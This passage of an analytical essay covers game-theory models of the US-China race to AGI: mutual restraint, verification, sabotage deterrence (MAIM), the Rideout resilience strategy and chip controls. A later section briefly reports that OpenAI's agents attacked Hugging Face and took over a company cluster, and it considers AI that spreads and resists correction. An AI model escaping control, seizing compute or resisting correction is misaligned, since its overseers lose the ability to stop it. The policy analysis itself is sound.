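This result is stronger than the one Abraham and colleagues reach, because in this example the second racer adds to the danger. When D is 500, a country whose rival is racing can expect −40 from holding back and −50 from racing, so it holds back. If the second racer added no danger, the country could expect 0 from racing and would race despite its fear. The example's assumption seems more realistic, since two hurried programmes can go wrong separately.

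Suppose that D is 200 again and that the payoffs recur in every period. AGI can't arrive for the first time more than once, so these payoffs are better read as the commercial and military gains from successive systems. Each country restrains itself until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently. A country that cheats gains 20 in that period, receiving 70 instead of 50, but loses 40 in every later period, when it receives 10 instead of 50.

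Let δ be the value a government places on a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. Restraint is worthwhile if 50/(1 − δ) is at least 70 + 10δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Restraint therefore lasts only if both governments value a payoff in the next period at least a third as much as the same payoff now. Most governments probably do in normal times, but a leader who expects to lose the contest within a year may not.

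In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth argues that the AI race is more like chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic, but only because they assume the danger is c however many countries race. Suppose that D is 400, and that the chance of disaster is 5 per cent with one racer and 30 per cent with two. A lone racer then expects 70 and its rival −10, while two racers expect −70 each. As in chicken, each country would like to race alone but would rather give way than have both race.

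In chicken, a country can make its rival give way by showing it will not stop, so an American president might rationally vow never to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same vow would only give China another reason to race.

### Mutual sabotage

A country can also try to get ahead by slowing its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players that can cooperate or sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but when they play only once, both choose sabotage because each does better by sabotaging its rival whether or not its rival does the same.

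Root then adds three features to the game: wonder weapons of the kind Mitre described, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the two countries more competitive and the situation less stable. If a wonder weapon is possible, a country that might lose everything to its rival's breakthrough has more reason to prevent it, and a country that expects sabotage has more reason to strike first.

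Repetition usually helps players cooperate, as in the example above, so its effect here is surprising. The effect of repetition depends heavily on how the game ends. Abraham and colleagues point out that if players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is last, they will defect in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Expecting that, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. Countries that think they can foresee AGI's arrival are in a similar position.

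The incentives begin to change only in the last version of the model, in which Root includes risks that accumulate. A 2 per cent chance of disaster each year, for instance, adds up to about 18 per cent over ten years. Root finds that cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. Such cooperation would be narrower than mutual restraint, since Washington and Beijing could agree to keep AGI from everyone else and continue racing each other.

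The weight this result deserves depends on whether sabotage works. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under their idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, no state would try to dominate through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. RAND's Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, sabotage offers less than Root's basic game assumes, though a failed attempt could still start a conflict.

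### Oversight at home as a condition of restraint

The models so far do not cover how one country would know that the other was holding back. Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the prisoner's dilemma paper, and Tobias Sytsma study this problem in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). In the first stage of their game, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. The second stage is a series of periods that lasts until AGI arrives. In each period, a state can comply with an arrangement for mutual restraint, race openly or cheat in secret, and neither state can directly see whether the other is complying.

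Sytsma and Moon's main finding is that a state can't make credible promises to other countries about AI unless it oversees AI development at home. If American officials don't know what American laboratories are training, they can't prove to Beijing that nobody is training a forbidden model. They recommend registries of computing power, licensing, facility audits and incident reporting, and argue that governments should treat these measures as part of national security as well as regulation.

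This gives new importance to the reporting duties that Matheny proposed in 2023 and Washington later dropped. In this model, companies' reports would help the government show a rival that it was keeping its word. Without a registry, the United States loses the option of agreeing to stop, though an official who cares only about competition might see one as a burden on American companies.

Either state can block restraint by staying opaque. Even if both prefer restraint, each may decline to build the means of verifying it because it doubts that the other will. The state that finds transparency harder therefore determines whether restraint is possible. Sytsma and Moon suggest that a country consider making transparency easier for its rival through technical assistance or shared monitoring. For the United States, that could mean helping China monitor Chinese AI companies, which is very different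 from the usual policies for winning a race.

Fear of catastrophe helps enforce the agreement. In the illustrative example, a country that breaks it gains 40 from the prize but bears 20 in extra risk, so fear removes half of the temptation to cheat. Inspectors would have to deter the rest. Sytsma and Moon find that the same pattern generally holds when a country cheats to reach AGI first.

### Why checking weakens near the end

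Detection deters cheating only if there is time left to punish it. According to Sytsma and Moon, that time shrinks as both sides come to believe that AGI is near, and verification becomes a weaker deterrent. In the illustrative example, suppose a government values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's if the game is still going. If the other side detects cheating within a year, restraint holds until the yearly chance of AGI ending the game passes about 63 per cent. If detection takes two years, δ has to be at least 0.58, and restraint fails once that yearly chance passes about 36 per cent.

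*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verification reduces the pressure to race early in development, when neither side is close, but can even cause a race later. A country that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy its own system before it is safe. The paper recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. Sytsma and Moon likewise want governments to design instruments, well in advance, that make a country's treatment after AGI depend on its conduct beforehand.

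In the example with a D of 200, guaranteeing the loser more than a quarter of the prize is enough to make restraint the better choice for both countries. With a 75–25 split, a lone accelerator can expect 70 from the prize and loses 20 to the risk, which leaves the same 50 it would get from restraint. The guarantee would be hard to enforce, because a country that had just acquired a decisive weapon would have little reason to hand over a quarter of the prize.

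Restraint can also fail while AGI remains far off. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing power keeps growing while both countries pause, so a country that secretly breaks the pause can cover the same ground sooner. In the paper's calibration, the follower starts six months behind and at first makes 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because there is less to absorb as the gap closes. After two years of a mutual pause, it would need less than six months. Cooperation remains worthwhile for almost 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but it is never worthwhile if monitoring costs twice as much.

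Gan takes his main inputs from a scenario and presents them as illustrations, so his dates are not forecasts. The mechanism he describes is more useful, in which an agreement to stop training models would become harder to keep each year unless it also limited the growth of computing power or made cheating easier to detect.

### Tegmark's claim that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, goes further than any of the RAND models. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he rejects the strategy of having democracies gain a clear advantage in AI and then bargain from strength. He argues that pursuing it virtually guarantees that China will do the same and that both sides will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race", in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line," whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser.

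Tegmark argues that racing is dangerous because researchers are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. If he is right, AGI is not a prize. He proposes developing what he calls tool AI, systems that people can control and that serve particular goals, under binding national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give quantitative evidence of its safety, much as drug makers must do before approval. He expects both countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, and then to press the rest of the world to follow.

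Tegmark says that RAND calls the strategy he rejects the "entente". Attributing that position to particular RAND authors would be fairer, since the models RAND has published since then reflect much of the same concern about racing.

A much weaker premise than Tegmark's is enough to justify restraint. In the illustrative example with a D of 200, restraint becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once each side that accelerates adds more than a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If D is 1,000, the threshold is 4 per cent. A government could therefore think that humanity would probably keep control of AGI and still decide not to race.

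In a comment below the essay, a reader identifies the harder disagreement, which is whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country in second place still benefits from AGI, so B is positive. Many people who want the United States to win would say that coming second is disastrous, which would make B negative. If the payoff for losing in the illustrative example is −100 instead of 0, a country that accelerates alone gains 80 instead of 40. Restraint is then the better choice only if D exceeds 800. Tegmark and his opponents can therefore agree about how dangerous AGI is and still disagree about racing.

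### Objections to the models

All three RAND models treat each country as a single player, although companies do most of the AI development in the United States. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set priorities and companies follow them. The recent pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit that assumption, because each company stopped on its own while its competitors continued. A company may also be more willing to gamble than its country would, because it can lose no more than everything it has. The D it considers is therefore far smaller than the harm to everyone else.

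*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives three answers to this objection. The US government may buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent, and it has already made awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also become more closely involved with them. And even if the links stay weak, an adversary might wrongly believe they are strong. This last answer is the most persuasive, since Beijing will respond to what it thinks an American training run is for, but it doesn't show that Washington could make the companies stop. In Sytsma and Moon's model, by contrast, a government has to build that power.

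AGI may also arrive gradually. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops it and that it is a sharp break from earlier AI. Mueller told RAND's podcast that AGI might not be a single unified system, and he warned that expecting one state to dominate after crossing a threshold is harmful. If the technology improves in many small steps, a country that comes second in one can recover in the next, and A − B shrinks. Gradual progress could still produce a large advantage, though. In another RAND model, which compares rival blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware and capital, the blocs converge under some conditions, but under others an early gap grows until the follower cannot close it.

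Speed may not always make AI more dangerous, either. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating the development of AGI could enhance strategic stability. For example, a faster transition could shorten the period in which governments are guessing about each other's progress. Abraham and colleagues suggest that haste might also cause small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow the hasty country down.

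These possibilities weaken the link between national speed and national danger, but they count less against the models, which define acceleration as giving up precautions for speed. In the models, a country that could go faster with the same precautions, for example by buying more chips, would have much less reason to hold back. The claim that racing is dangerous is therefore strongest when it concerns skipped tests and weak safeguards rather than the pace of progress alone.

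### What the models imply for chip controls

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country chooses only its own speed, and in Sytsma and Moon's, it can comply, race or cheat. In neither model can a country deny chips to the other side. The effect of export controls therefore depends on which of the model's parameters they change, and they could raise some and lower others.

Controls could make restraint easier by reducing what a rival gains from racing. Suppose they leave the United States with an 80 per cent chance of winning the illustrative prize when both countries act alike, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance by only 15 points. At a D of 200, accelerating then adds 15 to a country's expected winnings and 20 to its expected loss. Both countries do better by holding back, whereas at parity both would race.

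Two models from outside RAND support this point. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) extend earlier work, including that of Abraham and colleagues, to two states that choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. They find that a race is most likely when the two states are almost level. In Gan's calibration, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch a leader that stops, compared with 12 months otherwise, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe could therefore support chip controls because they make an agreement to stop easier to keep. This argument differs from the claim that chip controls give American safety work more time, and it applies only if there is an agreement.

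A large lead also creates a danger. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the follower takes the chance to race. Gan similarly finds that some domestic limits on risk make the leader's programme safer but raise the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing. Export controls might make the follower less likely to succeed, but they can't make it proceed carefully.

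Chip controls could also give China more reason to race. If Chinese leaders conclude from the controls that the United States would keep the benefits of AGI to itself, they will expect less from coming second, and A − B will grow. Beijing might also see the controls as a mild form of the sabotage in Root's game, since their purpose is to slow China down. In that case, a strategy of restraint that ends at the first hostile act would have ended in October 2022, when the United States imposed the controls. RAND's models cannot settle how Chinese officials interpret the controls, because the modeller has to supply that interpretation as an input.

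The same is true of the fear that is supposed to make both countries hold back. Suppose RAND's warnings persuade Washington that D is 500, while Beijing still thinks it is 200. In the original example, the United States will then hold back whatever China does, and China will accelerate. The United States can then expect −40 by its own estimate. Warnings of catastrophe can produce the cooperation that Abraham and colleagues describe only if they convince both governments, and RAND addresses most of its warnings to Washington.

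## The view that the United States should prepare for the race more than try to win it

Mutual restraint requires China's agreement, which Washington might never get, for several reasons identified in RAND's models of racing. Some RAND authors have therefore looked for steps the United States could take alone that would be worthwhile whether AGI came soon or late. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) set out six archetypal American strategies and identified several "no-regret steps" as a basis for a fuller one. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers should debate the merits of competing strategies because nobody can know exactly how AI will develop or change national security.

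In 2026 several of these authors arrived at a position between racing and stopping. They argued that the United States should try above all to get through the transition to AGI without a disaster and with choices still open at the end.

### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter weapons that a rival's AI might produce. They say this is not a strategy for winning the race to advanced AI and would not restrict the pace of progress.

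The name comes from nuclear planning. A country that could ride out a nuclear attack did not have to respond as soon as it thought missiles were coming. In RAND's podcast of September 2026, Mueller said that he and Frelinger were thinking of a longer process, the change in the superpower rivalry between the 1950s and the late 1960s. At first each side feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. Later both had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and could be fairly sure that no first strike would disarm them. Crises became less intense once waiting was less dangerous. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani called this ability to retaliate after an attack the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence.

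Frelinger, who started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, concludes from this history that "time is an asset." A president who can survive a mistake can wait for better information before doing something irreversible.

Suppose Chinese leaders believe an American laboratory is six months from AGI and does all its work at one site. Destroying the site might set the Americans back a year. If the company keeps copies of the model and spare chips elsewhere, the same attack might delay it by only a month but carry the same risk of war. The attack would then make little sense even to a leader who still thinks the Americans are about to win. Preparation could also make an American attack less likely, since a president who can counter new Chinese weapons has less reason to strike on a rumour of a breakthrough.

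Mueller had written about such attacks in the 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House. A state can discourage attacks on its AGI programme by making them unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology. Threats work badly against hacking, sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Rideout depends mostly on making attacks fail, which helps even if the attacker is never identified.

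### The danger in believing that the winner takes all

Frelinger and Mueller worry as much about what governments believe as about what AGI will do. Like Mitre, they fear that a government that expects the winner to dominate permanently may skip precautions, sabotage its rival or start a war, even if AGI would bring only a modest advantage. In the podcast, Frelinger said that misunderstandings are likely because the whole contest is about expectations of the future.

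A sprint to AGI also depends on several things going right. An unsigned blog review of the Rideout paper, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists five assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller find behind such a sprint: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals do not attack in the meantime, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be only about one in three. They are surely not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a plan can be fragile even when each of its assumptions is reasonable.

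Frelinger and Mueller compare the competition to shooting rapids rather than rowing in a regatta. A regatta crew sets its own speed and isn't harmed by losing, whereas in rapids the water sets much of the speed and much of the task is staying upright. Frelinger adds that nobody has mapped this river, so a channel that looked safe may end at a boulder.

The metaphor explains why they do not propose slowing down. Mueller thinks technological progress has great momentum and that governments have limited ability to influence it. This is the most debatable part of their case. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic and the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models show that companies and governments can affect the pace for a few weeks. It is much less clear whether they could do so for years while a rival kept going, and a strategy that does not count on it is prudent. But a government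 that assumes it has little influence over the pace will not put much effort into finding out whether it has more.

### What Rideout would build

In 2025, Mueller described measures for frustrating an attack, including hardening infrastructure, concealing AGI facilities and making them more resilient. These could mean backup power, a second site that can take over a training run, and better protection against hackers. The same money could instead buy a larger cluster of chips, which someone who wanted only to win the race would prefer and someone who wanted to stop it would not want built at all.

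The other half of the strategy is to react quickly to what a rival does with AI. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office coordinating the work. The centre would watch for dangerous military uses of AI, and the agency would help prepare countermeasures in time. This source is an anonymous blog and therefore weak authority for these details, though they fit the aims that Frelinger and Mueller state themselves.

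Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state can tell when its rival is about to reach AGI, yet they expect an intelligence centre to spot threatening uses of AI early enough to respond. The reviewer sees this as a contradiction, but the tasks differ, and the second looks easier. A navy that uses AI to hunt submarines has to put sensors in the sea and practise with them, whereas a laboratory can reach whatever counts as AGI inside a building. The reviewer's objection is stronger for cyber weapons, which a state can test in secret.

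Spreading a training run over distant sites also slows the exchange of results between chips. Storing a backup copy takes very few resources by comparison, but it gives a thief another place to steal the weights from.

### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

The best-known alternative to Rideout also borrows from the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy is to keep dangerous capabilities and advanced chips from spreading, stay competitive, and rely on deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

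Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a great power would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, as a threat to its survival. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. The threatened power would therefore try to stop the project. It could secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, go as far as attacking data centres. Because each side expects this, neither makes an open bid for a monopoly.

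MAIM connects the two framings more closely than any proposal by RAND authors. The same threat is meant to stop both a country that wants to rule the world and one that is merely reckless, and the state making the threat does not have to know which it faces.

Mazarr's objection that neither country could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons is one of several in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He also doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress could ever be good enough to justify a war, and he sees no obvious point at which to attack. A country might even speed up its work, since finishing before the attack would let it escape. He and two RAND colleagues expected "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each government studying the other's laboratories for the decisive moment.

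He thinks MAIM also gets the nuclear analogy backwards. In his account, the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because neither could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have published a response to critics, and the original proposal already contains two answers to Mazarr. First, sabotage need not mean hitting hundreds of targets. A state could delay a project at far less risk by quietly spoiling a training run, and might do that many times before it considered bombs. Second, MAIM describes the situation the great powers are already in, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt and a frightened state will disrupt them.

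The first answer responds well to the objection that nobody could carry out the threat, but it does little to address the risk of misjudgement, because a saboteur still has to decide which training run is dangerous. The second answer is harder to dismiss, and Frelinger and Mueller partly accept it, since there would be little point in preparing for attacks that nobody would make.

MAIM and Rideout differ on whether AI projects should remain vulnerable to attack. MAIM works only while each side can disable the other's projects, so every hardened data centre weakens it. Rideout is meant to remove that vulnerability, at least on the American side. Someone worried about catastrophe has a reason to hesitate over this, because a laboratory that no rival can stop has one less outside check on it if it becomes reckless. But that check would be worth having only if foreign spies could identify the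 reckless project and leave the careful ones alone, and Mazarr's doubts about intelligence are convincing on this point.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr calls his own proposal Resilient Equilibrium. It rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and probably by more than one technical route. Even where AI quickly produces a brilliant idea, people will still have to validate it and manufacture any resulting goods. If so, no single step would give one country the chance to dominate all the others, and no government would face a moment when it had to strike or lose everything.

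The proposal has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- **Intelligence.** Washington learns as much as it can about foreign AI programmes, and builds ways to detect misuse and loss of control.
- **Continued investment.** The United States keeps up in both developing and using AI, so that it never falls decisively behind.
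- **Resilience.** The country protects its AI infrastructure against attack and prepares the rest of society for accidents and misuse, with stronger cybersecurity, plans for disaster recovery and work on keeping AI systems under control.

He emphasizes resilience most. He admits that promises alone would achieve little, because the two governments do not trust each other enough, but says such promises could be a starting point for other measures.

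Mazarr cites reports on official thinking in Beijing as evidence that the present is calmer than MAIM assumes. According to most of them, Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. He accepts that this could change if a single, profound threshold came into view. The political scientist James Fearon gives him some support in the Perry World House collection. Fearon argues that even an AGI could not reliably plan the perfect first strike on a nuclear power, because nobody could test the plan and the defender could use decoys, change its routines or keep its systems off the network. He expects the larger danger to come from individuals and small groups with access to weapons of mass destruction, a danger that Mazarr's social resilience is largely meant to address.

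The four elements are harder to combine than Mazarr suggests. He would hide, disperse and duplicate parts of American AI to protect it from attack, but he would also be open about American policy to reassure China. A Chinese official who reads a promise of restraint and then learns of hidden data centres will probably doubt the promise. Concealment also reduces the transparency that restraint depends on in Sytsma and Moon's model.

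The Cold War suggests a partial solution. The United States could use satellites to count Soviet missile submarines as shipyards built them, without learning where they went at sea. Governments might similarly count each other's chips while leaving some locations secret. But a submarine carries a known number of missiles, while the same chips can serve customers one month and train a dangerous model the next, so governments would learn much less from a count about what the other side was doing.

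### Resilience as a way to win

So far resilience has been a way to survive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that it could also put a country ahead. He begins with five races that Mitre, Predd and the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl had distinguished in 2025, and calls them a pentathlon:

- developing AGI
- adopting AI throughout the economy
- supplying the AI systems that the rest of the world uses
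- turning AI into military and intelligence power
- avoiding a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large disaster

The last race on the list is unusual because nobody wins it by finishing first. Including it still matters because it makes managing risk part of the competition.

Jackson expects accidents to be a permanent feature of a world full of AI agents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated, tightly connected systems, because failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can intervene. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable agents to such systems. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

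Jackson argues that if accidents are frequent, governments should maximise the net benefit of AI, meaning what remains after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption, rather than the gross benefit. A country that reaches advanced AI first starts to see the benefits sooner, but also the losses. One that arrives later and limits its losses can gain more in the end. It can also learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and it may not have the pioneer's debts to pay off.

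He describes four futures. In the mildest, small accidents barely reduce the benefits. In the worst, the damage far exceeds the benefits but falls short of global destruction. In the two middle cases, costs are slightly below or slightly above the benefits. He assumes the runner-up's costs are 5 per cent lower than the winner's, and in both middle cases the runner-up eventually comes out ahead.

In an example with invented numbers, two countries each gain 100 a year once they have advanced AI. The winner of the sprint gets it two years before the runner-up, whose accident costs are 5 per cent lower.

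| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up's total overtakes, counted from the winner's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 162 years |
| 60 | 40 | 43 | About 29 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | About 6.4 years |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | About 2.8 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead throughout, because the winner loses money |

If B is the yearly benefit, C the winner's yearly cost, s the share of that cost the runner-up avoids, and H the head start, the runner-up catches up H × (B − C)/(sC) years after its own start. When costs nearly equal benefits, B − C is tiny, so even a small saving lets the runner-up catch up quickly. When costs are a fifth of the benefits, as in the top row, even a runner-up that avoided every accident would not catch up until ten years after the winner's start.

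The claim that slight resilience beats a head start depends on a pessimistic forecast of the damage AI accidents will do. Jackson himself says that resilience matters less in the favourable futures, and that incidents so far have done relatively little damage. The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that worries people who fear a wonder weapon, which is that the winner could stay ahead by reinvesting its early gains or stopping others from catching up.

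Even with those limits, Jackson gives someone who cares only about beating China a reason to pay for safety, which the rest of this debate mostly fails to do. He says that neither the White House's AI Action Plan nor China's main AI plans treat the ability to manage AI risk as a source of national advantage, though the plans include measures to reduce that risk.

The same reasoning also has a gap for anyone worried about catastrophe, because a country that maximises its own net benefit will spend heavily to protect itself and much less to prevent its systems from hurting others. Jackson expects damage to spread across borders in the worse futures, and thinks the country responsible will suffer some of it through diplomatic or economic consequences. How much is uncertain, and other countries would bear the rest, so the United States could follow his advice faithfully and still expose them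 to a great deal of risk.

### Two conditions for a good outcome

Frelinger, Mueller, Mazarr and Jackson mostly ask how to get through the transition, while Predd and colleagues, in their paper on common ground, ask what it should lead to. They argue that humanity can enjoy the benefits of AI only if people can live alongside it while keeping meaningful agency, the ability to direct their own affairs. They say the major powers also need a security order stable enough for anyone to build such an arrangement.

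The two conditions, peace and human agency, depend on each other. Governments that expect a war will hand decisions to machines if machines decide faster, even if that reduces human agency. And peace would be worth little to people who could not overrule their AI systems.

This gives Washington and Beijing a common interest even if they are not friends and do not share a view of AI. Predd and colleagues write that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed," a line that a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai picked out when it published a Chinese version. A country could lose that capacity to a rogue AI or to a rival, so people on both sides of the debate can endorse the aim while disagreeing about which loss is more likely. Agreeing on the aim does not settle how much risk of one loss a government should accept to reduce the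 risk of the other.

### Resilience and loss of control

None of these authors claims that resilience would stop an AI system that had escaped control everywhere at once. Mueller said in the podcast that he and Frelinger were looking at AI from a geopolitical perspective and that its development raised other concerns. The disaster he named was a ruinous war with China. Jackson excludes global catastrophe from his four futures. Mazarr includes loss of control, but he expects it to come as a series of separate events, some very serious.

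Resilience is a good response to events of that kind. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 through ordinary computer networks, and better defences and isolated backups would limit the damage from a similar attack. A country that practised recovering from such incidents would also learn something about the next one.

Recovery might not be possible if an AI system spread through much of the world's computing power and resisted removal. People usually recover from a disaster by rebuilding from what it has not reached, with help from elsewhere. A global loss of control might leave no place unaffected, and more time would not necessarily help if the system could defeat human attempts to correct it.

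Protecting the AI industry from China could even make this case worse. Spare sites, independent power and hidden data centres would hinder a Chinese saboteur, but they would also hinder operators trying to stop a system that had taken over several of those sites, as OpenAI's models took over one of the company's clusters in July. Engineers could fit a switch that shut down every site at once, but a saboteur would most want to control that switch. Someone has to decide whether the larger danger is a foreign attack on American AI or American AI that nobody can turn off, and the case for resilience does not settle it.

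The strategy is therefore a strong response to harms that a country can survive, but unsurvivable harms require something else, such as tests that a model must pass before anyone trains a stronger one.

### What happens to the American lead

The United States could prepare more and race less without giving up its lead. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Mazarr says the United States must not surrender a significant lead to anyone else, although he also speaks of "staying even," a more modest goal. All three value being near the front mainly because a country that fears it is losing may do something desperate.

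Rideout's cost is hard to judge. *Analytical Evaluation Report* says that Frelinger and Mueller call it relatively cheap, but objects that new agencies, spare capacity and protected sites would slow innovation in the middle of a race. Some of these measures certainly would. But insurance always looks wasteful in years when nothing happens, and losing its only large site to sabotage would slow a laboratory far more.

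The same reviewer raises a more serious objection. Nuclear weapons do not improve themselves, whereas AGI might. If each system quickly designed a better one, a country a few months behind might fall further behind every month, and riding out the transition would only postpone its irrelevance. Fearon's argument is partly reassuring, because even a state with enormous economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a country that kept its nuclear deterrent. But the deterrent would not prevent that country from losing its markets and much of its influence. An American official could reasonably think this outcome worth some risks to avoid, or worth almost any risk, and should find Rideout attractive only in the first case. Chorev's view that an AI advantage is hard to turn into dominance supports the first position, but it is a judgement about a technology that does not yet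 exist.

China's reaction could also undermine the plan. The reviewer warns that Beijing might take hardened sites and new defences as signs that Washington was preparing for a confrontation. During the Cold War, the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, partly because a country that could shield itself from retaliation might be tempted to attack. Of the measures Frelinger and Mueller want, backup data centres should cause little alarm on these grounds, but ways to defeat China's newest weapons might cause a good deal if they also threatened China's ability to retaliate.

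### Where export controls fit

Chip controls topped Matheny's list in 2023, but they are marginal or absent in this view. The exception is the MAIM proposal from outside RAND, which includes keeping advanced chips from spreading. None of Mazarr's four elements mentions chip controls, nor do the published summaries of the Rideout and common-ground papers. Jackson's argument about net benefits does not depend on them.

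By his arithmetic, controls that lengthened the winner's head start from two years to four would double the time the runner-up needed, from about 2.8 years to 5.6 in the row where costs are 98. But the controls would not reduce those costs, which determine whether the winner has anything worth defending.

For Rideout, restricting China's supply of chips could help or hurt. With fewer chips, the Chinese military would probably develop AI weapons more slowly, giving American engineers more time to prepare a response. But Frelinger and Mueller think the belief that one country will be left permanently behind is a cause of war, and a policy designed to keep China short of computing power gives its leaders reason to believe this.

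Mazarr's promise of restraint raises a similar problem. He uses "preempting" the other side's AI progress to mean attacking it. Most Americans would see a clear difference between bombing a data centre and refusing to sell chips for one, but Chinese officials who have already accused the United States of containment might not. Relaxing some controls would be one way for Washington to show that it meant its promise. Mueller's 2025 inducements included technology-sharing agreements, and advanced chips are the technology that China most obviously lacks.

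## Cooperating with China while restricting its chips

If the United States relaxed its chip controls to make a promise of restraint believable, it would lose part of the lead over China that many RAND authors want it to keep. But keeping the controls might prevent the two countries from reaching an agreement on safety.

The United States has reached at least one small AI agreement with China while restricting its chips. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The chip controls were then two years old, and Washington tightened them again on 2 December. Chase and Marcellino cite the agreement as evidence that the two governments can reduce AI risks together, though they call it "modest in scope." It also required little of either government, since neither had announced plans to give AI control of its nuclear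 weapons and neither has to admit inspectors. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model would require far more of both.

### Building on the nuclear agreement

Chase and Marcellino expect intense competition over wonder weapons but still see reasons to cooperate on them, because reassurance could keep a frightened rival from striking first. They think agreements on restraint and openness in advanced military AI would be extremely difficult. They suggest first extending the existing nuclear understanding to cover the risk that AI-enabled systems cause accidental escalation. For example, a ship-tracking system might mistake an exercise for an attack and recommend firing. Requiring an officer to confirm the recommendation would help, and neither navy would have to reveal how its system works.

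They would hold the talks through existing channels that the two governments have barely developed. RAND's newsletter quoted a passage in which they see "an urgency now" to lay the foundation.

RAND's *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security*, from the spring of 2026, makes a more cautious case. According to the abstract in Society Speaks, it starts from the premise that preserving the option of engaging China later serves American interests, and it proposes five lines of effort to preserve it. Acting on this premise requires much less trust than an agreement would. A serious accident could make both governments want a deal within weeks, and they would then need people who knew each other and checks that already worked. An official who expects nothing from Beijing today could still fund that preparation, but should also ask which options the chip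 controls keep open or close.

### Why a treaty fits badly, and the "AI cartel"

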